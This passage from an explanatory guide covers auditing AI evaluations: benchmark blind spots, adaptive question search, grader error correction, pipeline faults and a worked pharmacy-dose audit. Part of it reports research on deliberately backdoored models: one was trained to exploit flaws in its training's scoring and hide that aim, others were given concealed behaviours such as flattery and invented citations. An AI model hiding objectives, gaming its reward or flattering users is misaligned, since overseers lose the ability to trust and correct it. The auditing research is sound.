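The rest of the theory is less convincing. It assumes that scores rise almost in proportion to the underlying abilities. Wang checks this, but only against directions calculated from the same benchmark scores, so the check cannot cover abilities that those benchmarks miss. The theory also assumes that the solid is convex, meaning it has no dents. Wang argues that dents could only make the blind spot larger, but it isn't clear what a dent in a model's abilities would be or how anyone would look for one.

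A more basic problem is that the main bound rules nothing out. It is meant to limit how different two models with the same scores could be, and for one leaderboard it gives 21.2 units. But the set-up places every model within 5.05 units of the center, so no two can be more than 10.1 units apart. The bounds for the other two leaderboards also exceed the largest distance possible for them. Wang's claim that the blind spot is 52 to 127 times larger than the statistical noise relies on these bounds.

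The share of all abilities that the suite reaches depends on the total number of dimensions. Wang's three estimates of that total range from 6 to 184, so 4.8 dimensions could be 80% of it or less than 3%. The paper also reports that seven of the 12 benchmarks give 90% coverage, meaning 90% of the variation in the scores on those 12. This figure is useful for saving money on tests that repeat each other, but it does not measure coverage of failures.

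### Searching with new questions

Finding a failure that no existing item provokes requires asking something new. Random questions can find such failures, but most will produce good answers. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) built a system at Microsoft that uses earlier answers to choose the next question. They used it on assistants that answer questions about meetings.

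In each round, a planner chooses types of reasoning to test, such as remembering who said what or listing every decision. A generator reads the meeting transcript and writes natural questions of those types, and a check removes any that can't be answered from the transcript. The assistant answers the rest. A grader then scores each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counts as a failure. The grader isn't given what the planner was looking for, which should make it less likely to report a failure just because one was expected.

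The planner has to balance types of question that have already exposed failures against types it has hardly tried. It gets a priority score for each type:

priority = r + √(ln N/n)

r is the rate at which the type has produced failures (near misses count half), n is how many times the system has tried it, and N is the total number of questions so far. Suppose the system has asked 100 questions. One type has produced failures in 10% of 40 tries, so its priority is 0.10 + 0.34, or 0.44. Another has produced none in five tries, but its priority is 0 + 0.96. The second type comes next, because five tries are too few to rule it out.

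Of the adaptive questions, 7.1% exposed a failure, compared with 2.9% of the random ones. Across 20 transcripts and three assistants, the team collected 1,047 failures and 1,962 good answers to demanding questions. Over 60% of the failures were of three kinds: paraphrases more confident than the original, numbers with no basis in the transcript, and statements attributed to the wrong speaker. A developer could have listed "wrong speaker" in advance, but the search also provides questions that expose the failures and shows which kinds of failure are common.

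One model, GPT-5.2, did the planning, wrote the questions, checked them and graded the answers. If it misinterprets some kind of conversation, it may write no questions about it and may also pass bad answers. On a separate test set, the grader caught 81% of the failures, and 85% of the answers it flagged were real failures. But two-thirds of the answers in that set were weak or deliberately damaged. In the search, most answers are good, so false alarms probably make up more than 15% of what the grader flags.

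The search can generate new questions, but the grader still checks answers only for a fixed list of faults, so an answer that reveals a private remark about a colleague could score 5 for both faithfulness and completeness.

Automated auditing agents apply a similar approach to longer interactions. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model plays the user and simulates the tools while trying to draw out bad behavior from the model under test. Another model then scores the transcripts. Because the auditor can react to the tested model's behavior, it can find failures that appear only after several turns. People still write the starting scenarios and the scoring criteria, so their assumptions about what might go wrong affect what the tool finds.

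### Tasks that people find easy

Evaluators who want to challenge a strong model tend to write harder questions, so they may never think to test simple requests, such as a picture of a dog with five legs. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss university, to each write five questions that looked easy for people but that the leading chatbots of October 2025 failed. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that were unclear, too hard for people or too easy for models, which left 235 of about 287. The remaining tasks include counting objects, solving spatial puzzles and writing text of an exact length.

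By the time the team ran its tests, newer models could answer most of the text questions. GPT-5.5 got 84% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83%. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on the image questions with 67%, and no model got more than 57% of the questions that required counting things in a picture right.

Open models also tended to do worse on the benchmark than closed models with similar scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Researchers could not have found this difference by analyzing the index's own results, because the index didn't include these tasks. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the text questions fell from 79% to 74% when the researchers let it run code, even though running code ought to help with counting letters. They looked at such failures and found that models often wrote correct code but made mistakes when copying the text into it.

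The students were trying to defeat two particular models, so the questions may reflect those models' weaknesses and miss others. A low score is also weak evidence of how often a model fails at easy tasks in general, since the researchers chose questions that models did poorly on. There are only 235 questions, so some categories are very small. Nobody measured how well people do on the questions.

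*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) compares people and models on 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Newer models have since replaced both. The gap between people and models was far too large to blame on unclear questions.

### Reports from use

People who use a released model put it in situations that neither a student nor a planner would invent. They can also complain about anything, including faults that are on no list and that no grader scores. One user may be enough to discover that an assistant reads out private remarks from a meeting.

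But people report only what they notice. The participants in the Oxford medical trial could barely tell the models' right suggestions from wrong ones, so few would have known they had something to report. The Philadelphia police didn't know about Claude's false tip until Anthropic told them. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to how common a failure is, and developers also need to review samples of real conversations that nobody has complained about.

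A report also comes only after someone has encountered the failure. Developers can reduce the harm by releasing a model to a small group first. They can then turn each confirmed report into several test items with different wording, so that the next version is tested on more than the one conversation that went wrong.

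## Checking whether a suite would catch a failure that is there

A suite can have a test for every failure on a developer's list and still miss them all, because a test on the right subject may not distinguish a good model from a bad one. An auditor can look for this problem by reading the tests before running any of them. The later checks test whether the suite detects known faults, measure its graders' errors and inspect the software that runs it.

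### Would two different models get the same score?

You can check whether a test would catch a failure by writing down several policies (ways a model might behave), including the one the test is meant to detect, and working out what each would score. Suppose a test has 50 word problems, each containing two numbers, and the answer is always their product. A model that understands the problems scores 100%, but so does one that multiplies any two numbers it sees. Adding problems that need subtraction would give the two models different scores.

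*Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a formal procedure called a protocol-level identifiability audit. In the test, a model judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown, given some facts and rules. For example, if Rex is a dog and all dogs bark, "Rex barks" is true. Replacing the fact about Rex can make the answer "unknown", while adding that Mia is a cat does not change it. The researchers wanted to know whether a model changes its answer when, and only when, an edit changes the correct answer.

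They wrote seven policies as simple programs. One behaves ideally, one always keeps its original answer, and one changes its answer after any edit. The other four have faults that depend either on which letter stands for which answer or on how the evaluator gets the answer, which can be by having the model write a letter or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the letters. The table shows how the results change as the test records more.

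| What the test records | Observations per puzzle | Groups of policies it can tell apart | Faulty policies that look ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the original question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| + answer after an edit that changes the correct answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| + answer after a harmless edit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| + both ways of reading the answer | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| + all six assignments of letters to answers | 36 | 7 | 0 |

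All seven policies answer the original question correctly, so asking a thousand more such questions would not distinguish them. Two well-chosen observations from the full set of 36 are enough to identify the ideal policy. One is made after each kind of edit, and the two are read in different ways.

Real models also showed a gap between the two abilities. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 62.0% of the original questions correctly, but they answered the original correctly and responded properly to both edits only 32.4% of the time. In a smaller run, the models' main fault was failing to update their answers. When they had answered the original question correctly, they kept their answer after 91.8% of harmless edits but found the new answer after only 16.8% of the edits that changed it.

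The guarantee covers only the policies that somebody wrote down, and exposing an eighth policy might take another kind of question. The two kinds of edit also differed in form, because one replaced a fact and the other added one, so a model might have responded to an edit's form instead of its meaning.

The informal version of this check is still useful when nobody can write policies as programs. For example, a model that never changes its answer would get full marks on a sycophancy test in which the user always disputes a correct answer. The model would fail if the test also included conversations in which the user correctly disputes a wrong answer.

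### Planting known faults

A test that could distinguish two models in principle may fail to do so in practice. An auditor can check this by planting a fault and seeing whether the test catches it. The simplest way is to give the model bad instructions. Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to be strongly sycophantic, and its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. A developer could run a whole release suite on a model instructed this way. If no result changes noticeably, the suite is unlikely to catch the same fault when it arises by accident.

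An auditor can test the grader by planting faults in individual answers. The auditor also needs matching answers without the faults, because a grader that rejects everything would catch every planted fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses answers that rely on an outdated clause and pairs each with a correct answer. A catch counts only if the judge identifies the right fault, and the judge's score is its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate.

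The labels can be wrong too. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers tried to get models to repeat a false claim, and a judge flagged some answers labeled as having avoided it. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them as false alarms. Twenty-two contained some other real error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear.

Testing whether auditors can find a fault they haven't been told about is harder. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found it. That is encouraging, but with only four teams, the success rate for similar teams could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once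 they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or inventing citations about AI safety. They made four versions of each by combining two ways of teaching the behavior with two ways of training the model not to admit it. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

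The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best of the 12 additional tools. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of text for the model under investigation to continue. But on the hardest set of models, the average success rate across tools was only 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

Success also depended on the behavior. The next table compares chat alone with chat plus transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool.

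| Planted behavior | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 |
| Deferring to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 |
| All 14 behaviors | 35.5% | 30.9% |

An auditor who planted only the first behavior would conclude that Petri's transcripts do harm, but would conclude the opposite after planting only the second. The catch rate for one kind of fault is weak evidence of the rate for others, so auditors should plant several kinds.

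The agent sometimes had the evidence but still failed to identify the behavior. Petri's summaries clearly described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

These catch rates may be too optimistic for faults that arise naturally. The researchers warn that training a model narrowly on one behavior leaves traces that can make that behavior easier to find. They did not remove Llama's existing faults, so the agent might have received no credit for reporting a real problem that nobody had planted.

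### Faulty programs that official tests accept

Auditors can also look for real failures among answers that have already passed a test. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) did this for AtCoder, a programming contest site that judges programs with hidden tests. Developers use such verdicts to decide which programs count as correct when they train and evaluate models.

The researchers took 106 problems and 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. A coding agent saw each problem and one correct solution, but neither the official tests nor the programs under audit. It wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. If an accepted program gave an unexpected output, the researchers checked whether the program was really at fault:

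1. Eight accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output, and simple but slow solutions settled disputes.
2. A separate program checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules, since a program need not handle an input that the problem forbids.
3. The researchers ran the program again to confirm the result and ignored tiny rounding differences.

OpenAI's Codex initially produced 729 repeatable findings. The researchers withdrew 125 because a larger vote among accepted programs contradicted the expected output, and 15 because of rounding. The remaining 589 faulty programs were 2.9% of those audited. Five agents, including Codex, together found 906 faulty programs. The rule check mattered even more for the other agents than for Codex. Across all five, it removed 1,094 programs that had failed only on forbidden inputs, which is more than the 906 confirmed as faulty. People then reviewed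 a sample of 203 confirmed findings and overturned none.

The agents' tests are a useful addition to the official ones but not a replacement. Among programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's tests missed. The figure of 906 is a minimum, because it excludes any fault that none of the agents' inputs triggered.

### Correcting a score for grader error

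An auditor who has estimated a and b, the false-pass and false-failure rates, can rearrange the earlier formula to find s, the true success rate:

s = (score − a)/(1 − a − b)

In the earlier example, the grader reported 0.56, with a = 0.30 and b = 0.05:

s = (0.56 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.26/0.65 = 0.40

To estimate a and b, people grade a random sample of answers, both passed and rejected, without seeing the grader's verdicts.

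The estimates of a and b are themselves uncertain. Lee and colleagues give an approximate standard error for the corrected score:

√[score(1 − score)/n + (1 − s)²a(1 − a)/m₀ + s²b(1 − b)/m₁] / (1 − a − b)

Here n is the number of answers the grader scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failed and sound answers that people graded by hand. The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. With 1,000 machine-graded answers and 100 hand-graded answers of each kind, the margin in the example is about 10 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%.

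A poor grader does so much harm because of the divisor. In the table, the true rate is always 40% and the sample sizes stay the same.

| a | b | 1 − a − b | Reported score | Margin on the corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 41% | ±5 points |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 56% | ±10 points |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 62% | ±24 points |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 64% | ±74 points |

When a + b reaches 1, the grader passes failed answers as often as sound ones, so its score contains no information about s. This can happen even when the grader agrees with people on most answers. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, a grader that accepts almost everything looks accurate when most answers are sound.

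In the second row, raising the number of machine-graded answers (n) from 1,000 to a million would reduce the margin only from about 10 points to 9, because most of the uncertainty comes from the hand-graded sample. Ignoring the judge and grading 200 random answers by hand would give a smaller margin, about 7 points. The judge in the first row, however, improves on hand grading alone. In tests by Lee and colleagues, none of seven judges was accurate enough to improve on hand grading on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

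Comparing two models is riskier still, because a judge may make more errors on one than on the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5-7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points. For this judge, 1 − a − b was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

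Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Another method starts from the hand-graded average for each model and uses the judge only to refine it. It put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim when a judge is this poor, instead of picking the method with the most favorable result.

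An auditor also has to assume that the error rates from the hand-graded sample apply to the other answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The judge recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. Their hand-graded sample contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the assumption was plausible but untested for those pairs.

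### How often model judges are wrong

Some judges are very accurate on narrow tasks. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether a reported software flaw matched a known one. It agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings, and both errors were false failures.

*Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested another judge on 292 attempts to combine conflicting edits to a program. The judge accepted no bad attempts but recognized only 64.6% of the acceptable ones. This judge's scores would be too low, which is better than passing a bad attempt if the code controls something important. In a separate small sample with a different version of the task, though, a judge accepted two of the four bad attempts.

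Smaller judges tend to err the other way, by passing wrong answers. For the three best in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of errors were false passes. That share isn't the false-pass rate, because the share also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors by one judge on a set of health questions. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. On several benchmarks, the median of the three judges' grades was significantly less accurate than the best single judge.

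Cost is the best argument for model judges. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of getting a model to grade open-ended answers. Giving the model one clear rubric worked best, and in several cases a model grading this way matched or beat people without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The human comparison was a small pilot, and the researchers advise checking model judges against experts before relying on them.

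### Inspecting the pipeline

A hand-graded sample may not reveal a fault that occurs before grading, such as a setting that stops a model before it answers. Berriche and colleagues checked eight cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 types of fault. They found at least two types in every benchmark and eight in one, for a total of 34 out of a possible 120.

They first compared each benchmark's documentation with its published code. The documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they examined. They then changed one setting at a time where possible. When they changed the scoring, they could reuse the stored replies, which isolates the effect exactly. Changing the prompt or output limit required new replies.

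Some of the faults produced absurd scores:

- One benchmark stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts a new line while reasoning, so it never reached an answer. Removing the stop and allowing longer replies raised its score by 85.9 points.
- Another allowed five tokens per reply, but GPT-5.4's service required a limit of at least 16 and returned an error every time. The extractor found a few correct letters in the error messages, which gave the model 0.3%. With 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.
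- A third left unreadable replies out of the total. Only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies were readable, and both were correct, so it scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 gave 0.2%. With a consistent set-up that could read its answers, it scored 70.9%.

Counting empty, cut-off and unreadable replies, as Yang and Hou recommend, would catch many such faults. Another easy check is to send invented replies through the extractor and grader before testing any model. The invented replies should include a correct answer in an unusual format, a wrong answer that mentions the right one, and an empty reply.

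Answer keys need checking as well. Berriche and colleagues picked out suspicious questions by looking for disagreement between the models and the key. They checked 998 of these questions with an automated search of reference sources and confirmed that the key was wrong on 238, or 23.8%. That rate applies only to the suspicious questions, not to all questions.

When the team applied a consistent set-up to all eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On one benchmark, all four models specialized in cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. Some of the standard settings are debatable, so the new rankings are not necessarily correct. But a buyer who had used the old ranking to pick a specialist model might have picked one that ranked high because of its reply format.

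### Errors in the audit itself

Audits run on software too, and their errors can make a bad test look good. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, documented this in their own audit of five safety benchmarks with two small models. They edited questions and checked whether scores changed when the meaning changed and stayed the same when only the wording did. They describe five kinds of error:

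- **Edits that never reached the model.** On two benchmarks, one type of edit had no effect on the prompt. The researchers had repaired one file, but the scoring program built its prompts in another. A check of the repaired file alone would have found almost nothing wrong.
- **Unreadable answers.** The extractor could read only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong. When an edit changed the score, it had often just changed how many replies were readable.
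- **The wrong scoring rule.** One model scored 0.99 on a test of social stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. The program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice, so the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.
- **Mismatched statistics.** An early version calculated uncertainty as if the original and edited questions were unrelated, although they came in pairs. This made the margins of error unreliable.
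- **A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark.** On a bias test, a fair model should give the same answer when a person's ethnicity changes. The audit's main measure rewarded models for changing their answers, so it could make a fair model look like a broken test.

The researchers introduced one scoring error while fixing another fault. Their program compared the probabilities of the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic", but it received only the model's 50 most likely tokens. Usually neither label was among them, so the program assigned the same default label. Rewording a text then did not change the score at all, which looked like perfect stability. They noticed the error only when they inspected the underlying probabilities.

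Li and colleagues recommend publishing a log of every error found during an audit. Each entry should include the number a reader would have seen, how much the repair changed it, and whether an earlier repair had caused the error. They also recommend writing a test that fails on the old code, so that the same bug cannot return unnoticed. Their study covers only ten combinations of model and benchmark. None could earn their highest rating because two of the six required checks were not fully in place.

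### A worked audit

Suppose a pharmacy chain has an AI assistant that answers questions about doses. The chain tests it on a suite of 1,000 questions, a model judge compares each reply with a reference answer, and the assistant scores 94%. The chain wants to announce that the assistant's advice on doses is 94% accurate.

The auditors start by considering two policies, one that works out the dose from the patient's details and one that repeats the standard dose from the leaflet. Both would score 100% on the suite, because every question is about a healthy adult, for whom the standard dose is correct. Pharmacists then write 2,000 new questions in which the patient's age, weight or kidney function changes the dose, and the assistant scores 70% on them.

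The auditors inspect the pipeline before measuring the judge's errors, because repairing the pipeline may change the replies. They read the stored prompts to confirm that the patients' details reached the assistant. They also find that the test's output limit cut off 140 replies before the dose appeared. The live service has a longer limit, so they rerun those questions with its limit, and 120 of them pass. The score rises to 76%, and the auditors log the change.

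Next, the pharmacists write 60 faulty answers and 60 sound ones. The judge wrongly rejects two of the sound answers.

| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high | 20 of 20 |
| Wrong time between doses | 19 of 20 |
| Missing warning about another medicine | 3 of 20 |

The judge fails to notice most missing warnings because the reference answers give only the dose and its timing. The suite cannot support any claim about warnings until someone adds them to the reference answers.

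The pharmacists then grade a random 200 of the assistant's 2,000 answers for dose and timing. They find 150 right and 50 wrong. The judge had passed five of the wrong answers and rejected six of the right ones, so a is 0.10 and b is 0.04:

s = (0.76 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.04) = 0.66/0.86 = 0.77

The margin is about 4 points, compared with 6 from the hand-graded sample alone. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The new questions lowered the result far more.

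Finally, the pharmacists read all 480 answers that the judge rejected and find no tenfold overdoses. Catching 20 out of 20 planted ones suggests that the judge catches at least 86% of them, if the assistant's own errors are as easy to spot. With that allowance, the rule of three puts the rate of tenfold overdoses below about 1 in 500. The chain can now justify this statement:

> When a patient's age, weight or kidney function changes the dose, the assistant gives the right dose and timing for about 77% of questions like those tested (95% interval: 73% to 81%). It recommends ten times the correct dose in fewer than about 1 in 500 answers. We tested single questions written by pharmacists. We don't know whether the assistant gives necessary warnings, gets the relevant details from patients in conversation, or gives advice that patients follow correctly.
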